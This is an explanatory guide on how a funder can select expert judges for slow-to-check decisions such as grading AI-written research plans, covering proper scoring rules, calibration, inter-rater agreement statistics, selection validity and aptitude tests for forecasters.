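# How to identify expert overseers when the correct answers arrive years later

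## Why judges must be chosen before the answers are known

In expert oversight, a qualified person's assessment decides whether a piece of work goes ahead. This overseer, or judge, may referee a grant proposal, sign off a safety argument or grade an AI system's output. When work quickly proves right or wrong, an organisation can choose judges by their record. But for much important work, the ground truth, meaning the outcome that shows whether a judgement was right, arrives years after someone has had to act. The organisation then has to choose judges by indirect signs of skill. Researchers in forecasting, psychology and economics have studied which of these signs deserve weight.

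Suppose a funder is choosing 12 people from 200 applicants to grade research plans written by AI systems. The funder will pay for the plans they rate highly, but it takes five years to find out whether a plan worked. The grade is the target judgement, meaning the slow-to-check judgement that the funder is selecting people to make.

Researchers already ask experts for grades of this kind. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared plans from a language model before and after extra training, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their annotations. They also checked plans against a list of criteria, leniently counting a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all. These verdicts show which plans look better to specialists now, but we can't know whether the same specialists can pick out the plans that will work until someone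 carries out the research they propose.

### Waiting, and appointing the recognised experts

The funder could let all 200 applicants grade plans, wait five years and keep the 12 with the best records. But by then it would have spent five years of funding on plans it had chosen in some other way.

A well-designed experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years to produce results, so Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looks at old forecasts instead. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in very different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the figures needed to check them. A funder that waits years for results will therefore learn little unless it writes down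 at the start what will count as success.

Appointing people whom the field already recognises is quicker, but it assumes that the field can identify good judges. A funder that cannot grade the plans itself cannot easily tell who can, so it relies on the opinion of the applicants' peers. How reliable that opinion is depends on what the peers have seen. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), note that field studies of experts usually identify them by peer judgement, and that this works when the consensus reflects objective features of performance. Firefighters can say that a fire would have spread less under another captain because they watched it spread. A research evaluator's colleagues have mostly seen publications and arguments, and for recent plans they have no more outcomes to judge by than the funder has.

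*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) distinguishes expertise from forecasting skill. Résumés are enough to identify experts, but identifying skilled forecasters requires a setting that tracks accuracy. How much the two groups overlap is an empirical question.

An applicant's confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. He continued to feel certain even after reports from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value.

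### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had spent his studying the successes of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree but largely agreed. Following the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, they treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. On this account, intuition merits trust only if two conditions hold.

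1. The environment must be regular, so that stable relationships link the cues a person can observe to what happens next.
2. The person must have had prolonged practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and researchers later traced this ability to specific signs in the infants. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, but emerges only under conditions they can specify.

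Slow outcomes remove the second condition. If outcomes take five years to arrive, an evaluator who has graded 20 research plans a year for ten years has outcomes for only the first 100. By the time each one arrived, the evaluator may have barely remembered which feature of the plan prompted the grade. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that professionals get on their long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They add that the same people often receive plenty of good feedback on short-term tasks, and that the confidence they earn there spreads to tasks where they have no skill. An applicant may be excellent at spotting flawed statistical tests, and know it, but still be unable to predict which research programme will succeed.

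The argument applies only to intuition, and much of a grader's work is deliberate, such as checking a calculation or looking up how often similar projects succeed. A person can do these things well without having seen a five-year outcome. The argument also doesn't show that research plans are a regular environment. If success depended almost entirely on chance, no method of selecting graders would help, because no grader would be better than another at predicting it.

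The funder would struggle to replace human judges with a statistical formula, because building one requires a measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases. The funder is short of both for the same reason that its applicants are short of practice. Where formulas can be built, they often do at least as well as judges. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8.

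### The Brier score

The funder can test applicants on proxy questions, whose answers are available now or will be soon. Suppose it finds ten older research plans, five of which succeeded, and asks two applicants, Ruth and Tomas, to estimate the probability that each plan succeeded.

| Applicant | Stated probability | Plans | Successes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
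| Tomas | 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Tomas | 10% | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

The last column is the Brier score, which Brier devised for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, and some authors still use that scale.) Ruth scores 0.5² = 0.25 on every plan. Tomas favors the correct outcome on eight plans, scoring 0.1² = 0.01 on each, and the wrong outcome on two, scoring 0.9² = 0.81 on each. Tomas's total over the ten plans is 1.70, an average of 0.17, which is better than Ruth's 0.25.

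Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. Suppose an applicant believes that a plan has probability p of success and states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The applicant controls only the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. The applicant therefore gets the best expected score only by stating their true belief. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition.

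Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If the funder penalized applicants by the plain gap, someone who believed 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper rules. The logarithmic score, another common one, depends only on the probability given to what actually happened, and its penalty is infinite for anyone who called that outcome impossible. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how statisticians built these rules into a general method during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

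### Calibration and discrimination

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often plans succeed, since half of the plans she put at 50% succeeded. Tomas is less well calibrated, because 80% of the plans he put at 90% succeeded, as did 20% of those he put at 10%. But Tomas has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, and Ruth has none.

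The Brier score combines the two. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the standard decomposition, which on the 0-to-1 scale reads

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall success rate. Here f is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the success rate in each group of forecasts and the overall rate. For Tomas that is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 in both groups. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the probability he gave and the success rate in each group, which is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. His score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17, as before. For Ruth, discrimination and miscalibration are both zero.

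Discrimination is harder for the funder to obtain than calibration, because the funder can correct poor calibration itself. Once it knows that Tomas is right 80% of the time when he says 90%, it can read his 90% as 80%, which lowers his score to 0.16. Brier had noticed that a similar correction was possible in a set of 85 rain forecasts, where the observed frequency of rain rose with the stated probability and the forecaster only needed to adjust the scale. But the funder can't use Ruth's forecasts to rank plans, because she gives every plan 50%.

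Language models can also discriminate well without being the best calibrated. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes a 2026 experiment that trained language models on resolved news questions, using five different proper scoring rules as rewards. The model trained on the Brier score discriminated best, while the model trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

Scores also depend on the questions. If half of all plans succeed, a forecaster who always states the success rate scores 0.25. If one in ten succeeds, the same method scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which looks far better than Tomas's 0.17 but reflects no skill. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, so all 200 applicants should answer the same questions.

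### Validity

A good score on old plans is useful only if people who score well also tend to grade new plans well. This is usually measured by validity, the correlation between a selection measure and skill at the target judgement. Validity runs from 0, where the measure carries no information, to 1, where it ranks people perfectly. (Kahneman and Klein use the same word for the regularity of an environment.) Atanasov and Himmelstein compare the validity of dozens of measures, from intelligence tests to past accuracy.

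Even a modest correlation between a measure and skill (the measure's validity) is useful when the funder can select a few judges from many applicants. If both follow a bell curve, the top 12 of 200 applicants score, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean on the measure. Their expected advantage in skill is those two standard deviations multiplied by the validity. At a validity of 0.3, the typical appointee would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in skill, better than roughly 73% of applicants. At 0.5, the typical appointee would be better than about 84%.

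Nobody can compute how well a measure correlates with five-year grading skill until the five years are up. Most published figures relate a measure to accuracy on questions that resolved within months, so the funder has to judge how much of that relationship would hold over the longer delay.

### Honest reports and measured skill

Gneiting and Raftery describe scoring rules as serving both elicitation, where they encourage people to think carefully and report honestly, and evaluation, where they measure how good the reports were and rank them. Writers on the subject often treat these purposes as one, because rewarding each person according to a proper score serves both. But the two can conflict when the score decides who gets a post.

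*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for one prize. The first believes an event has probability 0.8, and the second believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster gives a 20% chance. By reporting something above 0.9, the first would win whenever the event happens, an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty the strictly best policy. They propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning. Over many independent events, the lottery picks the most accurate forecaster with near certainty, but on a handful of questions, a funder who used it to keep forecasters honest would sometimes appoint the wrong person.

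The timing of rewards can also discourage honest forecasts. A research plan can fail in its first year but can usually succeed only at the end, so a grader who is rewarded when the outcome is known, and who prefers earlier rewards, gains by overstating the chance of failure. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove the general result and find the pattern among 202 forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% if the answer was due on a set date and 36.4% if the event could occur early. The comparison is observational, but the difference remained when they compared each forecaster with themselves and balanced the topics. Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the bias to be larger in longer ones. They favour settling all rewards on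 a fixed date.

A ranking can be wrong even when every forecaster is completely honest, because the funder may have too few questions to tell them apart. MacKay imagines a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question, competing against one who knows the true probabilities. For events near 50%, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of coming out ahead after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

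Without an answer key, it is even harder for one scoring scheme to both encourage honest reports and identify who knows more. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) proves that no payment scheme can guarantee truthful reports on unverifiable questions unless its designer assumes something about what the participants know. Paying people to agree with one another draws out what they all know, which does little to help a funder find the applicant who knows more. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) tested schemes that score students' grading of one another's work without a key. The schemes whose scores best tracked grading quality were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting, although adding a statistical model of the graders reduced this trade-off in some cases.

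The funder first defines the target judgement and checks that experts agree on it. It then screens the 200 applicants and scores those who remain on questions with known answers. For this it borrows what it can from the methods used to select superforecasters, people with top accuracy over many resolved questions. It next asks whether short-range accuracy carries over to five years. Where answers are missing, it scores applicants against one another. After seating the panel, it revises its choice as outcomes arrive.

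## Define the judgement and check that experts agree on it

An expert asked to grade a research plan might grade its originality, the soundness of its methods or its chance of success. The funder needs to decide which of these it wants before it tests any applicants, and to write down the later event that would show whether a grade was right. For its five-year judgement, it might write:

> State the probability that, within five years of funding, an independent team will reproduce the plan's main result. Two named referees will decide this from the published record on a fixed date. An abandoned plan counts as a failure.

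This wording specifies the deadline, the evidence and who decides. It also makes explicit some choices that the word "success" leaves unclear. For example, a study that refutes its own hypothesis would count as a success if another team reproduced the refutation. A funder that wants only positive findings would have to add that condition.

Writing down the terms in advance can expose mistakes. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot at a global bank in which staff set pass marks for AI systems before seeing results. In the process, they found two thresholds in the wrong order and a design in which the AI model graded its own output.

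The funder can test its definition of success on finished projects by giving two experts the full record of each project and asking whether the plan succeeded. If the experts disagree even when they know all the outcomes, waiting five years won't settle the grades on new plans either.

### Errors, predictions and contested standards

Some target judgements consist of finding errors in a plan, such as a sample too small to detect the effect under study. Someone can often check these errors now, though checking takes time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct before deciding whether it was significant. A second human reviewer typically raised about a quarter of the points that the first had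 raised, so two reviewers can both be right and still produce very different lists. The funder should therefore measure whether experts agree that a given error is real.

Other judgements predict consequences. An event will settle them, but only later, and until then well-informed people can reasonably give different probabilities.

Quality ratings may never have a ground truth when the standards are contested. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) asked three people with business-school grading experience to write their own marking schemes for open-ended case questions. They often gave different partial credit to the same answer, and no later event would show which of them was right.

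An overall grade usually combines several judgements, which makes it harder to agree on. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed an AI service's answers to the public. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.83 on whether an answer had the right scope, but only 0.29 on whether it was fit to publish. Only some answers had two reviewers, so these figures are indicative, but they support asking graders several narrow questions.

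### Measuring agreement

Suppose two experts each decide which plans to fund in two batches of 20. The first batch is mixed in quality and the second is mostly strong. In each batch, the experts disagree on six plans, with each expert funding three that the other rejects.

| Batch | Both fund | Split | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
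| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 7 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mostly strong | 14 | 6 | 0 | 70% | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The last three columns correct for agreement that would arise by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the definitions. Cohen's kappa, for two graders, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the mixed batch each expert funds half the plans, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. In the strong batch each expert funds 17 of the 20, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. This is higher than the experts' actual agreement of 0.70, so kappa is negative.

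Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical grades, estimates the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between plans rather than from differences between graders or random error.

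All three fall below zero in the strong batch, even though the experts agree just as often, because the plans vary little in quality. The same thing happened in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla. Two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.894. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that switching to AC1 changes the model of chance and does not repair kappa. A high AC1 on a batch with hardly any bad plans also doesn't show that the experts would recognise a bad one. The funder should test agreement on plans that differ widely in quality, and also look at the raw agreement.

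### How unreliable grades limit selection

Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose the funder scores applicants by how closely their grades match an existing expert's. If the experts disagree, an applicant's score depends on which expert supplied the answer key. Say that scores from two different keys correlate at 0.3 across applicants, so the test has a reliability of 0.3. If the test would have a validity of 0.5 without this error, its actual validity is 0.5 × √0.3 = 0.27. When the funder picks the top 12 of 200, the typical appointee is then better than about 71% of applicants, where an error-free test would have given 84%. However well designed the test is otherwise, its validity cannot exceed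 √0.3, or 0.55. (Error in the funder's later measurements of skill also lowers the correlation it observes, but doesn't make its appointees any worse.)

The formula also gives an upper limit on how well the grades themselves can predict success. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports how far experts agreed on 98 research ideas, half of them written by AI. Most ideas had two ratings. When the researchers repeatedly split each idea's ratings into two groups at random, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.262 on novelty and 0.123 on feasibility. If 0.123 is the reliability of a single reviewer, the correlation between a typical reviewer's feasibility rating and any later outcome can't exceed √0.123, or about 0.35.

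Averaging several reviewers' scores improves reliability if their errors are independent. The average of k reviewers' scores, each with reliability R, has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). To reach a reliability of 0.67, the funder would need about six reviewers per idea for novelty and 15 for feasibility.

These limits apply to the typical grader, and an individual can exceed them. An expert who sees something that everyone else misses will agree poorly with the others but may still predict well. Graders can also disagree for reasons other than error. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that grant reviewers usually agree only weakly or moderately, often because they emphasise different aspects of a proposal.

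### Experts grading AI outputs

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) investigated this kind of disagreement in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented user messages. They scored each response on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm, using five-point scales with a written description of every point. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

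They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the study's cutoff of 0.40 for poor reliability. Some of their widest disagreements were over responses about suicide and self-harm. The least reliable factor was "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system, with an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a more lenient colleague gave a 4.

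In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said they gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In general, one of the two paid most attention to users' cultural context and the other to avoiding direct harm. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and said there was no objective test for a good response.

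Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging the ratings produces a standard nobody holds. The evidence is strong on boundaries, where the strict psychiatrist's stated rule accounts for nearly all of those 2s. It is weaker on the other factors, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot separate a stable philosophy from inconsistent grading. Splitting the question could remove part of the dispute over boundaries. All three psychiatrists could check whether a response contains a statement that it comes from an AI, and the organisation that commissions the grades could decide, as a matter of policy, whether that statement is required.

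A second study is closer to the funder's task. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 21 AI-written analyses and plans for predicting which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The experts did not know which system had written each one. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was −0.15 for a single expert and −0.36 for the average of the two.

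The experts' grades differed by only 0.67 points on average on a seven-point scale, which is too little to suggest that they held opposite views. All the plans answered the same prompt, and average grades were a little above 5, so this may be another case like the mostly strong batch. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries of legal cases, where kappa was −0.11 although two annotators gave identical marks 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Yao and colleagues also list a poor rating form, too little training and real ambiguity as possible causes, but two experts grading 21 plans are too few to tell which one applies. Whatever the cause, the grades could not be used to rank the plans, because the experts' average disagreement was larger than the 0.39-point difference between the two groups of plans the study compared.

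Experts can agree much better, even about politics. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard for political neutrality developed at Forum AI, which builds automated graders from expert judgement. Senior experts turned their reasoning into a flowchart. Graders first classify the user's request, because a user who asks for one side of an argument should get it, while a question about what a government should do calls for a balanced answer. They then apply named rules, each with examples of passing and failing, and give a yes-or-no verdict. Two experts who judged about 160 responses reached an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on which way the non-neutral responses leaned.

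The explicit rules and the sampling probably both helped the experts agree, since Goldfarb and colleagues deliberately included extra examples of rare categories. But the experts were agreeing on whether a response met Forum AI's definition of neutrality, which its designers don't claim is the only or best one. The designers had made the contested choices before the grading began. A funder can also settle the contested parts of a standard first, then select people for how accurately they apply it.

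### Finding the cause of disagreement

Low agreement has several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor rubric or missing information | Written reasons show graders answering different questions | Rewrite the instructions or supply the missing facts |
| Too little variation between plans | Grades bunch together and raw agreement is high | Add clearly weak and clearly strong plans |
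| Unskilled or careless graders | Graders contradict their own earlier grades or miss checkable errors | Train or replace them |
| Different values | Each grader is consistent, and their reasons survive discussion | Choose a standard, or report the views separately |

The easiest test is to have graders mark some of the same plans again a few weeks later without seeing their first grades. If they disagree with themselves as much as with their colleagues, differing philosophies can't be the main reason they disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time in cases of atypia, a borderline abnormality.

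Borgohain and Mariathas also show why the funder should check for missing information. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on AI-written medical answers. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. But fixing the prompts would remove only some of the disagreement, because these differences in uncertainty explained just 3.4% of its variation.

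Written reasons help the funder tell whether graders disagree because one overlooked something or because their values differ, provided that they write them before seeing one another's grades. If one grader mentions a flaw that the other missed, they may agree once both know about it. If both cite the same facts and reach opposite conclusions, they are probably weighing those facts differently. People can invent reasons after the fact, so the funder should check whether a grader's stated rule predicts their grades on new plans.

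In adjudication, another expert reviews the disagreement and decides. Forum AI refers cases of deep disagreement to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree. A vote produces a usable label but doesn't show that it is right. Jafari and colleagues also warn that long discussion can make experts conform to one another. The funder can guard against this by having graders mark new plans separately after the discussion and checking that their reasons still differ where their views do.

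Even perfect agreement doesn't prove skill, since graders can share a mistake. Proving skill requires testing graders on cases with known answers, such as plans with planted errors.

### When to stop and redefine the task

Ali and colleagues propose using a measure only if kappa is at least 0.6, and otherwise revising the rubric and grading again. Their pilot recorded no agreement statistics, so this rule is untested there. Forum AI aims for an alpha of at least 0.67. James notes that no threshold has universal acceptance, but the funder needs to set one before it sees the results. For error-finding and quality grades, a workable rule is:

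1. Have at least three experts separately grade about 50 plans, ranging from clearly weak to clearly strong. Go on to selecting graders if alpha is at least 0.67. If the result is close to the line, add more plans, because even with about 160 responses the 95% confidence interval for Forum AI's neutrality score ran from 0.60 to 0.83.
2. If alpha is too low, use re-rating and written reasons to find the cause, fix it and test again on new plans.
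3. If alpha is still too low after two revisions, stop. Split the judgement into parts that experts can agree on, or choose one of the competing standards and state it openly.

Experts need to agree on whether a predicted event happened, but they can disagree beforehand about how likely it is. The funder should apply the agreement threshold to their verdicts on finished projects. If the verdicts meet it, the funder can start selecting forecasters even when the experts' forecasts for new plans differ widely, because it can eventually compare those forecasts with the outcomes. If they don't, the funder should rewrite the definition of success before testing any applicants.

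## Screen candidates by credentials, aptitude tests and working habits

Once experts agree on what counts as success, the funder can screen its 200 applicants. None of them has a record of scored answers yet, so it must start with their CVs, a short test or a few weeks of observed work. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between possible signs of skill and forecasting accuracy from 16 manuscripts. The median correlation was 0.20, excluding signs that depend on past accuracy. They also recalculated many of the measures for 515 members of the Good Judgment Project, which entered a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015.

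The table combines both sets of results. A positive figure means that people who scored higher on the measure forecast more accurately.

| Type | Measure | Correlation with accuracy | What the funder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Education | −0.01 to 0.13 | A CV |
| Credentials | h-index (publications and citations) | 0.00 to 0.15 | A CV |
| Credentials | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 to 0.09 | One question |
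| Knowledge tests | Political questions answered correctly | 0.10 to 0.20 | A short test |
| Reasoning tests | Numeracy, patterns, cognitive reflection | 0.09 to 0.34 | A short test |
| Thinking style | Actively open-minded thinking | 0.00 to 0.15 | A questionnaire |
| Belief updating | Smaller changes of forecast | 0.45 to 0.51 | Weeks of forecasts |
| Belief updating | More frequent changes | 0.31 to 0.49 | Weeks of forecasts |
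| Coherence | Probabilities that obey the rules of logic | 0.39 to 0.50 | A short test |
| Written reasons | Length | 0.12 to 0.22 | Forecasts with reasons |
| Written reasons | Comparison with similar cases | 0.18 to 0.32 | Forecasts with reasons |

The studies differed in their participants, questions and scoring, so small gaps between rows mean little. Most of the questions were about politics or economics, and half of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within 81 days. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the evidence from other fields as thin.

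### Credentials and reputation

Education and citation counts barely predict who will forecast well. More educated people did slightly better in one group of volunteers, but not among paid online workers, and holders of advanced degrees had no advantage in the Good Judgment Project. One medical study found no correlation between physicians' h-index and how accurately they predicted whether treatments would work in trials. Physicians who had worked on a trial were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting its results than outsiders.

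Self-rated expertise is an unusually clear example of a reliable but invalid measure. When Atanasov and Himmelstein split each forecaster's questions into two random halves, self-ratings on one half correlated at 0.97 with self-ratings on the other, but self-ratings had zero correlation with accuracy.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested credentials on a task closer to the funder's. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), they asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would try at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The experts' accuracy did not correlate with their academic rank, citations or field.

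In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer technical questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts expected colleagues with better qualifications and longer experience to do better, but these expectations were a poor guide to performance. A funder that asks senior researchers to recommend graders may therefore learn little that isn't already on the candidates' CVs.

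Specialists can also be too hopeful about their own area. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes researchers forecasting whether other teams would get the same results as published laboratory studies. The researchers put the probability at 75% or more in 63% of their forecasts within their own specialty and 51% of their forecasts outside it. They were slightly less accurate within their specialty, although the difference could have been due to chance. This matters for the funder, whose target judgement is also whether a result will reproduce.

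### The case for credentials

Most of these studies compare people who already know a good deal. If everyone in a study has the relevant degree, the study can't show how much worse people without it would do. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula gives its effect:

restricted correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the correlation in the full population and u is the spread of the measure in the restricted group divided by its spread in the population. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and equally tight at every level.

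Suppose that among all adults, knowledge of a field correlates at 0.5 with skill at grading research plans, and that knowledge varies only a third as much among people with doctorates in the field. The correlation among doctorate-holders would then be just 0.19. A study of them alone would make knowledge seem hardly to matter, even though a random member of the public couldn't do the job.

DellaVigna and Pope's results fit this pattern. Credentials didn't predict which academics were more accurate, but the academics as a group predicted the size of the effects better than students and online workers did. They were no better at ranking the incentives, though, which is closer to what a funder does when it ranks plans. Önkal, Yates and colleagues (2003) found something similar in currency forecasting when they compared 40 professionals with 57 well-informed amateurs on forecasts a day and a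 week ahead. The professionals were usually more accurate, although many amateurs beat many professionals.

The funder can therefore require enough training to understand the plans and then ignore further differences in seniority. The low correlations in the table apply to applicants who all meet this requirement. A knowledge test would check for the minimum more directly than a degree, and applicants could also rate how sure they are of each answer. In two tournament samples, people who were overconfident on a political knowledge test forecast slightly worse, with correlations of about 0.15.

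### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Reasoning tests predict accuracy better than CVs do. In the Good Judgment Project, a combined score from four such tests correlated at 0.27 with accuracy, and a combined score from the two free ones did just as well. If the funder picked its top 12 applicants on a measure with a validity of 0.28, the typical appointee would be better than about 71% of applicants. With a validity of 0.10, which is typical of credentials, the typical appointee would be better than about 58%.

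*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test built for this purpose. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery*, a public software version of the reasoning tasks, shows how they work:

- **Denominator neglect.** The candidate has five seconds to choose between two lotteries, one with 10 coins and one with 400, and should pick the one with the higher proportion of gold. Two gold coins in 10 (20%) is better than 60 in 400 (15%), but 60 looks like more.
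- **Bayesian updating.** The candidate watches balls drawn from one of two boxes and revises a probability after each draw. Suppose that one box is 60% blue and the other 40%, and that four of the first five balls are blue. The probability that they came from the bluer box is then 77%, and the probability that the next ball is blue is 55%.
- **Impossible questions.** Some of the general-knowledge questions have no correct answer. In an earlier study, people who skipped such questions forecast better, with a correlation of 0.46.

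Other tasks involve completing number series, reading graphs and extending a trend.

The main study had 1,194 participants. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives an example of a forecasting question that asked for the annual change in US food prices in May 2024. Participants gave a range of values with probabilities attached. To compare errors on questions with different units, Setti and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the series' past values. They then used forecasts from three rounds to predict accuracy in two others, following a plan they had registered in advance.

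Himmelstein and colleagues report that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, meaning the differences in average error from one forecaster to another. This corresponds to a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, between test scores and accuracy. The figure doesn't mean that high scorers are right 75% of the time, or that anyone could foresee three-quarters of events.

The funder couldn't get a correlation of 0.87 in an hour, because the forecasting questions take weeks to resolve. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used only the cognitive tasks and found a correlation with accuracy of about 0.67 among the 1,194 participants. The tasks therefore explain about 45% of the variance in accuracy (0.67²).

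Even 0.67 is probably too high for the funder's applicants. The participants forecast economic and other series that laypeople could understand, and everyone answered the same questions, which makes differences in skill easier to detect. If the applicants are mostly researchers who vary half as much in reasoning ability as the participants did, the range formula lowers 0.67 to 0.41. Grading research plans also requires specialist knowledge that the test doesn't measure, which would lower the figure further.

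The test is better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tasks gave more information about people of below-average ability. Himmelstein and colleagues found that the top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as known superforecasters, but only two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. A funder that kept only the top quarter would have rejected a third of these superforecasters. It would be safer to reject the bottom third or half and choose among the rest by other means. The funder should take legal advice before using the test, since employment rules can limit tests that resemble IQ tests.

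### Making the test shorter

The full set of cognitive tasks takes about 103 minutes, or 343 hours across 200 applicants. Merkle and colleagues wanted to know how much of that time was necessary. They treated each task as a single item in a statistical model, in which a person's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ)).

θ is the person's ability, β is how easy the task is and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. They used the fitted model to calculate how much each task would narrow the estimate of a given person's ability, then divided this by the minutes the task takes.

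An adaptive test uses these figures to choose the next task. Everyone starts with the task that is most informative about an average person. After each task, the program re-estimates the person's ability and picks the remaining task that should be most informative about someone at that level. University entrance tests such as the GRE work similarly.

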